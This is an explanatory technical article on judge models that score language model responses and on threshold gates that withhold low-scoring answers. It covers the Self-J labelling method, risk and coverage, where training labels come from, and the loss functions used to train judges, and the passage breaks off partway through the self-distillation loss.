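# Judge models that score language model responses, and their use in deciding whether to answer

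## What a judge model and a gate do

A judge model takes an instruction and a response to it and outputs a single number, the quality score, that estimates how good the response is. Developers use these scores to compare chatbots, train them and pick the best of several drafts. A system can also use the score in a gate, a rule that decides whether the user sees the response. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system shows the response; otherwise, it does something else. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) calls answering under such a rule selective instruction following.

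Chat assistants need a gate because of how developers build them. Developers start with a pre-trained language model and fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, until it follows instructions in general. Users then send this answering model instructions unlike those in the training set, and Ye and Ng attribute many of its failures, such as invented facts, irrelevant material and unhelpful advice, to this mismatch. The model still produces a response, and a bad response often reads as smoothly as a good one.

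In Ye and Ng's notation, the answering model receives an instruction x and produces a response y′. The judge model takes both as input and outputs a score z. The gate accepts y′ if z ≥ η, where η is a threshold, and discards it otherwise. This rule works the same way for any kind of judge model. Ye and Ng's judge was a version of Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023 that is now very old, fine-tuned by a method called Self-J. The arrangement is still current, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it selective answering. The model answers first, and a separate estimator then withholds the answer if its confidence is below a threshold.

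In reference-free scoring, the judge receives only the instruction and the response. In reference-based scoring, it also receives a reference answer, which is a trusted answer to the same instruction. The reference makes grading much easier. With a mathematics problem, for example, the judge only has to compare the response with the reference, whereas without one it has to solve the problem or rely on how the response looks. But a system that already had a trusted answer could just show it, so references are for training and testing, and a gate in use has to work without them.

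An apparently simpler option is to tell the answering model, in the prompt, how sure it must be before it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models far more cautious, but the share of abstentions fell by 0.8 percentage points. Frontier models seem to do somewhat better. Moon cites four that abstained more as the threshold rose, though at the higher thresholds they still scored below a model that always abstains.

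A threshold outside the model does not rely on the model to follow it. If the operator raises the threshold, the gate lets through the same responses or fewer of them. Developers can also train the answering model itself to decide whether to answer, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each model trained that way has one answer rate, which its operator cannot easily adjust afterwards.

### Poor responses and dangerous requests

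The system in Ye and Ng's work declines to execute an instruction when the judge model scores the response too low. A safety refusal, such as declining to help someone with a poison, depends instead on the request, and would be right even if the model could answer perfectly. The gate may withhold a response to a harmless instruction. It would also presumably pass a clear and correct answer to a dangerous question, because the rating prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not harm.

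A system can run both checks. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes filters in which each score has its own threshold and action. The checks run in a fixed order, and the first one to fail determines the action. If an unsafety score is too high, the system shows nothing. If the response passes that check but an uncertainty score is too high, the system might put "I am highly uncertain" in front of it. The paper uses "abstention" for the unsafe case, while work on selective answering uses it for answers that are probably wrong. Selective instruction following concerns only poor responses.

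Some questions have no answer in the material given. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes recognizing such questions from its own task, in which a model should abstain when it would answer wrongly, even if another system would answer correctly.

### Ten responses and one threshold

Suppose an answering model has produced ten responses, A to J, and a careful expert has graded their true quality from 1 to 10. Responses with a grade of 6 or more are good enough to show. The judge scores the responses without seeing these grades, and the gate applies a threshold of 6 to the judge's scores.

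| Response | True quality | Judge's score | Gate at 6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8.1 | accepts | good response shown |
| B | 9 | 7.4 | accepts | good response shown |
| C | 8 | 5.2 | withholds | good response lost |
| D | 7 | 6.8 | accepts | good response shown |
| E | 6 | 5.7 | withholds | good response lost |
| F | 5 | 6.5 | accepts | false acceptance |
| G | 4 | 3.9 | withholds | poor response stopped |
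| H | 3 | 5.3 | withholds | poor response stopped |
| I | 2 | 4.4 | withholds | poor response stopped |
| J | 1 | 2.7 | withholds | poor response stopped |

The gate lets through four out of ten responses, so its coverage (the share it lets through) is 40% and its abstention rate (the share it withholds) is 60%. Response F is a false acceptance, because it passes although it is not good enough. The gate also withholds two good responses, C and E, which the user never sees. It reduces the share of poor responses among those shown from one half to one quarter, and raises their average true quality from 5.5 to 7.75.

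That "one in four" is what the literature calls risk. If the gate accepts a set A out of N responses, then

coverage = |A| / N, and risk = (false acceptances) / |A|.

The "false acceptance rate" here could be 25%, because F is one of four accepted responses, or 20%, because F is one of five poor ones. Readers need to know which denominator the rate uses.

Moving the threshold changes everything at once:

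| Threshold | Coverage | False acceptances | Risk | Good responses lost | Average quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 2 | 29% | 0 | 6.9 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 2 | 7.75 |
| 7 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 3 | 9.5 |

Lowering the threshold increases coverage and, as Kamath and colleagues note, usually increases risk. But lowering it from 6 to 5.5 reduces risk, because it lets in E, which is a good response. With thousands of responses, such irregularities mostly smooth out. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold is the standard way to show how well a scoring method separates good responses from bad ones.

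Either number alone can mislead. Zhang and colleagues compare one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions that get a wrong answer. A fair comparison measures each method's risk at the same coverage.

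Researchers also evaluate a judge without a threshold, by measuring how well its scores correlate with trusted ones. The Pearson correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and is 0.85 for the ten responses. Kendall's tau has the same range but depends only on the order of the scores. Ten responses make 45 pairs; the judge puts 38 of them in the same order as the true grades and 7 in the opposite order, so tau is (38 − 7) / 45, or about 0.69. These are respectable figures, yet a quarter of the responses the gate shows are still poor. Adding two points to every score would change neither figure, but the gate at 6 would then accept eight responses, three of them poor.

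Ye and Ng use the Pearson correlation for scores of single responses and Kendall's tau for a ranking of 95 chat models by their average scores. A high tau is limited evidence that a judge will work well in a gate, because the gate acts on single responses, and the judge's errors on those can cancel out in an average.

A system can also use the same scores without a gate. In best-of-N sampling, the answering model produces N responses to one instruction and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Ye and Ng did this with 32 responses at a time. Best-of-N always returns a response, so if all 32 are poor, the user still gets a poor one, and it may not be the best of them because the judge can misscore responses.

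### From the reject option to open-ended instructions

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is much older than language models. Its usual starting point is C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which is about systems that sort patterns into classes. Such a system estimates the probability that a pattern belongs to each class. Under Chow's rule, it picks the most probable class unless that probability is below a threshold T. If it is, the system rejects the pattern, typically for a person to handle. Chow proved that this rule gives the best possible tradeoff between errors and rejections.

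The proof assumes exact probabilities, but in practice they are estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that when the estimates are wrong, a single threshold may not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class can do better. Separate thresholds did better at every rejection rate they plotted in their test on remote-sensing images of farmland, though they set the thresholds on the same test images they used to report results. A judge's quality score is even further from a known probability, so Chow's guarantee does not apply to it.

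Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, sort the later methods by the information the rejector uses. One kind of rejector filters inputs before the predictor runs, which saves computation, but it can do little more than spot inputs unlike the training data. A second kind is combined with the predictor in one model. A third kind, which Hendrickx and colleagues call a dependent rejector, uses the predictor's output. A judge model that reads the response is a dependent rejector. It can catch a bad response to an ordinary instruction, but only after the response has been generated.

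*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the now standard vocabulary of risk and coverage to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Kamath and colleagues applied it to question answering, and to the situation that worries Ye and Ng, where users ask about things the training data did not cover. They trained a model on one set of questions about text passages and tested it on an equal mix of that set and an unfamiliar one. The obvious score to threshold was the probability the model gave its own answer, but the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions.

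A second, much simpler model served as a basic judge, predicting whether the first had answered correctly. It used only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training examples included some questions from a third set that was also unfamiliar to the answering model. With accuracy on answered questions held at 80%, the second model let the system answer 56% of questions, compared with 48% using the answering model's own probabilities. Perfect selection would have allowed 75%, so most of the possible gain remained.

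Machine translation researchers also needed a way to score output and decide whether to use it. A translation service has no reference translation for a sentence a customer has just typed in, and professional translators waste time repairing output they should have thrown away. Early work sorted translations into correct and incorrect. In *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems*, Specia, Cancedda and colleagues (2009) predicted a continuous score instead, arguing that the boundary between good and bad is hard to find and that some uses need more than a yes or no. They used up to 84 features, such as sentence length and the number of alternative translations per word. On a scale from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 4 (fit for purpose), the predictions were off by about 0.6 to 0.7 points, enough to put a borderline sentence on the wrong side of a threshold.

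*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that year's comparison of automatic translation scorers. Judges built on large language models were the best at telling which translation system was better overall. But on single segments of text, which is where a gate would work, older methods that compare the translation with a reference ranked highest.

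Ye and Ng took the accept-or-withhold rule from Kamath and colleagues and applied it to instructions of any kind, such as writing a letter, fixing code or explaining a disease. These often have no right answer to check a response against, so errors can't be counted until someone decides how good a response must be. Ye and Ng therefore plot the average quality of the accepted responses against the abstention rate, where earlier work plotted risk. In their experiments, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, supplied the true grades by rating each response beside a reference answer it had also written.

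## Where the training scores come from

A judge model learns from labelled examples. Each contains an instruction, one or two responses and a label, which is either a score or a record of which response is better. Training takes thousands of labels, and the judge can learn any consistent error in them. Labels can come from people, from a stronger model or from the answering model itself.

### Ratings by people

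The most direct method is to pay people to rate responses. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the chipmaker Nvidia collected ratings from about 1,000 annotators in the United States. The annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, such as correctness. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

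The annotators agreed poorly at first. Cohen's kappa for helpfulness was 0.465, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines, extra reviews and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706. Dropping samples on which annotators still differed by more than 2 points raised it to 0.791. By then the team and its contractor had discarded about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 rated responses.

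Some of that improvement is automatic, because the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. The filtering also removed the responses people disagreed about most, leaving few of them to train a judge on. The team also removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the annotators had no expertise in programming or other languages.

Nvidia's later dataset fills those gaps but cost much more. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, including software engineers and people with science degrees, label 40,476 samples by comparing two responses instead of rating each one. One contractor's annotators mostly gave firm preferences, while another's, who handled the multilingual samples, gave more near-ties. The contractors' training may explain this difference, or the multilingual prompts may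 have been easier. If the training explains it, each label depends partly on which contractor hired the annotator.

### Scores from a stronger model

A strong language model can label responses without human annotators. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, trained a judge called Auto-J on GPT-4's judgments, using 3,436 comparisons between two responses and only 960 ratings of single responses. For each rating, GPT-4 wrote one critique with a list of criteria for that type of task and another without it, then merged the two critiques and gave a score.

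People had already chosen between the responses in the comparison datasets, so Li and colleagues could discard any comparison where GPT-4 disagreed with the human choice. They had no human ratings to check GPT-4's ratings of single responses against, and those ratings are the labels closest to what is needed for deciding whether to answer.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons to avoid GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 chose the better response in only 86% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, which limits the quality of any labels copied from it. GPT-4 also favours its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. Finally, OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of the resulting data.

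Copying GPT-4 also makes a judge look good when it is tested against GPT-4's ratings. Auto-J's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. But GPT-4 matched people's choices in only 61.9% of the comparisons in Li and colleagues' test. That test was strict, since it allowed ties and counted a match only if it held when the order of the responses was swapped.

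### Preferences between pairs

Comparisons can pick up differences that a coarse rating scale misses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated responses and said which of each pair they preferred. Their preferences correlated closely with the differences in rating (0.90), but in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they consistently preferred one response. Reward models trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well on RewardBench, scoring 93.0% for helpfulness ratings and 92.7% for the best version trained from scratch on preferences.

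Preference labels are a problem for a gate because the better of two responses may still be bad. Filtering the dataset can make this worse. HelpSteer3 let annotators mark a pair as "Neither response is valid" and removed every sample that received such a mark. This took out of the training data some of the clearest examples of the hopeless responses a gate is meant to catch.

Pairs can also come from ratings. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 rate 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 rated four responses to the same instruction together, which helped keep its ratings consistent. The team averaged each response's four ratings and treated the response with the higher average as the winner of each pair.

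The resulting reward model, UltraRM, is one of the models Ye and Ng compare with Self-J. Less than half of the training data for its main version came from GPT-4 (340,025 of 749,702 pairs), although they describe it as distilled from GPT-4. The other pairs were human preferences, including votes in online communities. Adding the human data raised the model's average accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 66.8% to 71.0%. But on the one test set that had no counterpart in the training data, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%, so the human pairs seem to have helped mainly with material similar to the training data.

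Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because raters often disagree. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other.

### How Self-J makes its labels

Self-J gets its labels from the answering model, which rates its own responses. The models that Ye and Ng tested were very bad at this without help. On 850 test items, their ratings of their own responses had an average correlation of just 11.46% with GPT-4's (Ye and Ng multiply Pearson correlations by 100). Self-J therefore shows the model a reference answer while it rates. The labelling has five steps:

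1. The answering model writes one response to each of 30,000 instructions. GPT-4 has already written a reference answer to each.
2. The answering model receives the instruction, its own response and the reference. It compares the two answers in writing and rates the response from 1 to 10. This is z₁.
3. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, processes the response and the reference. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how close the texts are. Converted to a scale from 1 to 10, it becomes the second score, z₂.
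4. A weighted average combines the scores: z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂.
5. The combined scores become whole numbers from 1 to 10, spread evenly so that each number covers a tenth of the responses.

Ye and Ng chose the weight α using 150 further examples that already had trusted ratings. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one whose combined scores correlated best with those ratings.

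Suppose the answering model gives a response 8 out of 10, the converted similarity is 5, and α is 0.6. Then

z = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8.

A response's label, from 1 to 10, depends on how its combined score ranks among all the responses. A response ranked r from the bottom among N gets the label 10r/N, rounded up. For example, if 16,500 of the 30,000 responses have a lower combined score, the response ranks 16,501st from the bottom, which is in the sixth tenth, so its label is 6.

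Ye and Ng motivate the formula with a piece of probability. The chance that a response deserves score z is a weighted sum over possible reference answers:

q(z | x, y′) = Σᵢ wᵢ q(z | x, yᵢ, y′),

where yᵢ is one possible reference and wᵢ depends on how likely that reference and the response are to occur together. Ye and Ng use similarity in place of wᵢ. But with a single reference, the equation would multiply the rating by the weight, whereas Self-J averages the two. They mention multiplication as an alternative. The average is better understood as a practical way to combine two noisy measurements, and the case for it rests on the results.

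### How well the labels track GPT-4's ratings

The table shows how each score correlates with GPT-4's ratings of the 850 test items, for two of the five answering models and averaged across all five.

| Source of score, with reference | Vicuna-13b | Llama-2-13b-chat | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 42.81 | 59.04 | 48.25 |
| Self-rating | 55.13 | 40.26 | 47.85 |
| Both combined | 60.77 | 64.72 | 59.98 |
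| GPT-3.5-turbo's rating | 66.58 | 73.35 | 70.42 |

Most of the self-ratings' accuracy comes from the reference, which raises their correlation from 11.46 to 47.85. Similarity is about as accurate on average, but self-ratings are more accurate for Vicuna-13b and much less accurate for Llama-2-13b-chat. Combining the two scores works better than either alone for all five models.

Averaging helps because the two scores make different mistakes. If two scores with the same spread each have correlation r with the truth and correlation ρ with each other, their average has correlation r√(2/(1 + ρ)) with the truth. Averaging two identical scores (ρ = 1) would therefore gain nothing. The rise from 0.48 to 0.60 implies a ρ of roughly 0.28, so the self-ratings and the similarities are fairly weakly correlated. Adding similarity to GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings helped less, raising the average from 70.42 to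 73.09.

A correlation of 0.60 means that the combined scores account for only about 36% of the variation in GPT-4's ratings (0.60 squared is 0.36). GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheap model even in 2023, accounts for about 50%, so a developer willing to use its ratings would have had better labels than Self-J's. Self-J is attractive because it doesn't need another model's ratings, so it is important to know how independent it really is.

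### Is Self-J independent of GPT-4?

Ye and Ng describe Self-J as "independent of GPT-4 without distilling the estimation scores". The claim about distillation is accurate for the training set, because none of the 30,000 labels is a GPT-4 score. However, the process uses OpenAI's models in several other places.

Ye and Ng used 150 ratings to choose α. They call these ratings "human-labeled" when describing the method, but their list of datasets gives GPT-4 as the source. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the ratings are used only to choose among eleven values of α, and most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either score alone. A developer with no rated examples could set α to 0.5 and likely lose little.

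OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 also supplied the embeddings. GPT-3.5-turbo extracted the ratings because the answering models did not always put them in the required format. Ye and Ng note that people or another program could do this instead. Other embedding models exist, though a worse one might produce less accurate similarity scores.

The training scores depend much more on the reference answers. Both halves of every label compare the response with an answer that GPT-4 wrote. If GPT-4's answer is wrong, a response that repeats the mistake gets a high similarity and probably a high self-rating. A good response that takes a different approach gets a lower similarity. Ye and Ng used GPT-4 because their instructions lacked good answers and human ones would have cost too much. Self-J could use answers from human experts, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

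The test also depends on GPT-4, which graded responses against its own reference answers. This gives a judge trained to recognize how close a response is to GPT-4's answers an advantage over one trained partly on human preferences, such as UltraRM. Some of Self-J's measured accuracy may be agreement with GPT-4's preferences, and only a test against human ratings could show how much.

Self-J does not use GPT-4's scores, but it depends heavily on GPT-4's answers. This still saves money, because a reference takes one GPT-4 call per instruction, while rating takes one call per response. For five answering models, GPT-4 wrote 30,000 references instead of rating 150,000 responses. The legal difficulty remains, however. According to Wang and colleagues, several providers prohibit using their models' outputs to develop competing models, and reference answers are outputs just as scores are.

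### Evenly spread labels are ranks

The last step of the labelling turns the number into a ranking within each answering model's own responses. A label of 6 means that the response falls in the sixth tenth of those responses, counting from the worst, not that it earned 6 out of 10.

If a stronger model had written the response with the combined score of 6.8, perhaps only 7,500 of that model's 30,000 responses would score lower, and the same response would get a 3 instead. GPT-4's ratings of the test responses averaged 6.69 for WizardLM-13b and 6.17 for Ye and Ng's own 13-billion-parameter model. But the training labels average 5.5 for both models, because they are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

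Even if every response from an answering model were fit to show, a tenth of them would get a label of 1, and a gate at 6 would withhold half of them if the judge reproduced its labels exactly. The same gate would show half the responses from a model whose responses were all useless. An operator can therefore use the score to decide which responses to withhold first, but needs a separate set of responses with trusted grades to find where acceptable quality begins.

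Spreading responses evenly across the labels also distorts the differences between their combined scores. A tiny difference can move a response up by a label or more where many responses have similar scores, while responses at the extremes can share a label despite large differences. The formula combines two whole-number scores from 1 to 10, which have at most 100 combinations, so many of the 30,000 responses must tie. A perfectly even spread would have to give some tied responses different labels.

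Ye and Ng presumably spread the labels evenly so that the judge could not do well by always guessing the most common score. Because the ranking covers all kinds of instruction together, the labels also keep some useful differences between tasks. Their own model's responses averaged 5.32 on coding and 7.45 on academic subjects in GPT-4's ratings, so its coding responses should get more of the low labels, as a gate requires.

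### Labels in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since put much more work into checking preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) began with 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of pairs. They used search engines, ran code and consulted language models, but made the final decisions themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on these labels, found the human-checked pairs that it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs to label next.

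Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. After that, the process ran without people. It accepted pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's preference and used language models to judge the others. Adding discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels seem to have been backwards.

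Liu and colleagues also measured how much the human work improved the reward model. In the first round, filtering by language models alone improved it by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. A second experiment varied what the annotators were given. Those who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, hardly more than language models alone. With notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, annotators added 1.1 points, and with the full set of guidelines and tools they added 3.2.

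The team acknowledges that scoring responses one at a time has proved more effective, but they chose pairwise comparison because they could not hold people and language models to one shared standard for absolute scores. Such a standard can be written down as a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Li and colleagues wrote 332 criteria by hand for 58 types of task. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift since then towards rubrics that a model generates for each instruction.

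Experts can write good rubrics, but this is slow and expensive, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalibratedRubric*. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists several faults in generated rubrics: missing requirements, criteria that mix several qualities, criteria that reward the wrong thing, and overlapping criteria that in effect count one quality twice.

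Some of these faults can be fixed. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics for a task, chooses the one that best separates responses, then adds missing criteria and removes poor ones. Its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's. Chen and colleagues drop criteria that different judge models apply inconsistently, which raised agreement with human labels on one benchmark from 0.604 to 0.743 (kappa). The filter needs no human labels, but judges that share a bias would agree with each other, so the filter would not catch it.

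Stronger models still do much of the labelling. In *CDRRM* (2026), both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them learn from a teacher model's output. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) also uses a teacher model, which writes the rubric from the instruction alone and then scores each response separately. Many earlier methods derived criteria by comparing a good response with a bad one, which can miss any requirement that both met or both ignored. For example, if neither response kept to a word limit, the comparison gives no reason to include that limit in the rubric.

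Existing preference labels serve only as a filter. Liu and Wang kept a pair if the teacher scored the preferred response higher, which left 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. In most of the rejected pairs, the teacher had scored the other response higher. Some of those preference labels may have been wrong, in which case the filter removed correct scores.

Their rubrics contain hard rules, which a response meets or fails, and principles, which it satisfies to a degree from 0 to 100. The final score is

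S = (hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles).

The second part is always below 1, so good style can never make up for a broken rule. A response that meets two of three hard rules and scores 80 and 60 on two principles gets 2 + 140/202, or about 2.69. For an instruction with only one hard rule, even a perfect response gets 1.99. These scores can rank responses to the same instruction, but a gate with one threshold for all instructions would need rescaled scores.

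## How the judge learns to output a number

A language model condenses the text it reads into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, then uses it to give a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single digit. To get a score, developers can add a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, or they can use the probabilities of the digits. They can also make the judge write a critique before it scores.

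| Judge's output | Label | Loss for one example | Work to score a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, regression | Score z | (ẑ − z)² | One pass over the text |
| Linear layer, pairs | Which response is better | −log σ(ẑ₁ − ẑ₂) | One pass over the text |
| Score token | Score z | −log p(z) | One pass over the text |
| Critique, then score token | Critique c and score z | −log p(c, z) | One pass, plus one step per token of critique |

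Here ẑ is the linear layer's output and p is the model's probability for a token or a text. In the pairwise loss, response 1 is the preferred one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

The last column matters for a gate because the user has to wait for the judge. Writing a 300-token critique adds 300 sequential steps. The other judges read the instruction and the response only once, so they should all take about the same time, though software can make a difference in practice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) timed two judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, using the same hardware. The judge with a linear layer took 5.5 minutes and the one that used digit probabilities took 2.1, because fast serving programs support the digit version without modification.

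### Training a linear layer

Regression uses squared error as its loss. Suppose the judge cannot tell a group of responses apart, and half of them have the label 4 and half the label 8. The output with the lowest average loss is the mean, 6. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean label, given what the judge sees, also has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the labels. Doubling every score and adding 3 would leave the correlation unchanged but greatly increase the squared error. Squared error therefore keeps the scores on the same scale as the labels, which helps if a gate compares them with a fixed threshold.

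Pairwise training uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response 1 wins is σ(ẑ₁ − ẑ₂), where ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the judge's scores for the two responses. If the judge scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the probability that it wins is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the judge scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training needs pairs of responses, but the trained judge can score a single response. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so training doesn't determine what score a good response should get.

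Annotators often record how much better one response is than the other, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers have adapted the loss to use this. Llama-2's developers tried subtracting a margin from the score difference, ranging from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". With a margin of 3, a lead of 2 points falls short, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Others have trained on a probability between 0.65 and 0.95 that the preferred response is better, rather than treating it as certain.

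People chose all these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between levels such as "slightly better" and "better" from the data. Their models predicted the strength of new preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. But these boundaries apply to the difference between two responses, so they do not show whether a single response is good enough to pass a gate.

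### Score tokens and Self-J

A judge can also learn to output the score as an ordinary token. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(z), which depends only on the probability the judge gives to the correct score z. Suppose the correct score is 6. One judge gives a probability of 0.4 to 6 and 0.6 to 7, while another gives 0.4 to 6 and 0.6 to 1. Both have a loss of 0.92, although the second is much further off. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, object to cross-entropy for this reason. The problem would disappear with unlimited data, because cross-entropy is lowest when the judge's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. With limited data, the judge will make errors, and cross-entropy does not penalise large errors more than small ones.

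Self-J uses score tokens. Ye and Ng fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-13b for each of their five answering models, with two passes through each set of 30,000 labelled responses. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. Because they prompt the judge for a rating from 0 to 9, they subtracted 1 from the labels, which ran from 1 to 10. Every score is then a single digit, which most models represent as one token. Most models need two tokens for the number 10, so getting its probability would take an extra step.

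The judge is a classifier with ten classes, but Self-J does not simply take the likeliest one. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

z = Σ c · p(c | x, y′), for c from 0 to 9.

Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 to the scores 3, 5, 7 and 9. Then

z = 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.8.

### Why the mean suits a threshold

In this example, the most likely digit is 7. Suppose that for another response the judge gives a probability of 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 9. The most likely digit is again 7, but the mean is 7.2. A gate with a threshold of 6 would accept both responses if it used the most likely digit, even though the judge put half its probability for the first response on 3 and 5. If the gate used the mean, it would accept only the second response.

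The mean also gives the operator finer control over the abstention rate. If all scores are whole numbers, raising the threshold from 6 to 7 withholds every response that scored 6. The mean can fall anywhere between 0 and 9, so the operator can raise the rate in smaller steps.

Finally, the mean is less sensitive than the most likely digit to small changes in the probabilities. If the probabilities of 5 and 7 in the example changed from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.36 and 0.34, the most likely digit would drop from 7 to 5, but the mean would only fall from 5.8 to 5.68.

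The most direct evidence comes from Chiang and colleagues, who read one trained judge's scores in both ways. Across four test sets, the scores' average Pearson correlation with the true scores was 0.521 when the judge output a single digit and 0.617 when they took the mean.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the likeliest digit with using the mean to pick the better of two responses. They mostly tested general-purpose models that had no training as judges. Using the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without a critique, using the mean instead of the likeliest digit raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

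Much of this gain came from breaking ties. The most likely digit was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama, and in those pairs the mean picked the right response about 70% of the time. Rounding the mean to a whole number removed more than half of the gain. *ALMA* (2024) also uses the mean to break ties, since several responses can all get a 9. According to the paper, asking the judge for several scores and averaging them also works but takes more compute. A gate never compares two responses, so ties matter less to it, and these accuracy figures may overstate how much it would gain from using the mean.

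The mean does hide one thing a gate might need. A judge that gives 0.5 to 2 and 0.5 to 9 has a mean of 5.5, and so does one that gives 0.5 to 5 and 0.5 to 6. The first response could be terrible. Wang and colleagues also tested a cautious version, which subtracts a measure of how far the score could fall below the mean:

cautious score = m − √E[max(m − X, 0)²],

where m is the mean and X is a score drawn from the judge's probabilities. This gives 3.0 for the first response and 5.1 for the second. It improved accuracy only slightly, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. It might help more in a gate meant to stop very bad responses, but their tests covered only comparisons between responses.

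### Self-distillation

Reference answers made Self-J's labels much more accurate, but the judge has to work without them. Ye and Ng try to carry over some of their benefit through self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to copy the outputs of a stronger teacher. Here the teacher and the student are the same network with different prompts. The teacher's prompt includes the reference answer and the student's does not. Each training example goes through the network both ways, and its loss is

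L = −log p_T(z) − β log p_S(z) + γ KL(p_S ‖ p_T),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, β = 2 and γ = 0.3.

- **−log p_T(z)** trains the network to predict the label with the reference in view. This is the easier task, since the label came from comparing the response with that reference.
- **−β log p_S(z)** trains it to predict the same label without the reference, as it will have to do in a gate. With β = 2, this counts twice as much.
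- **γ KL(p_S ‖ p_T)** pulls the student towards the teacher. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_S(c) log(p_S(c)/p_T(c)), is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It grows quickly when the student gives a high probability to a score that the teacher thinks unlikely.

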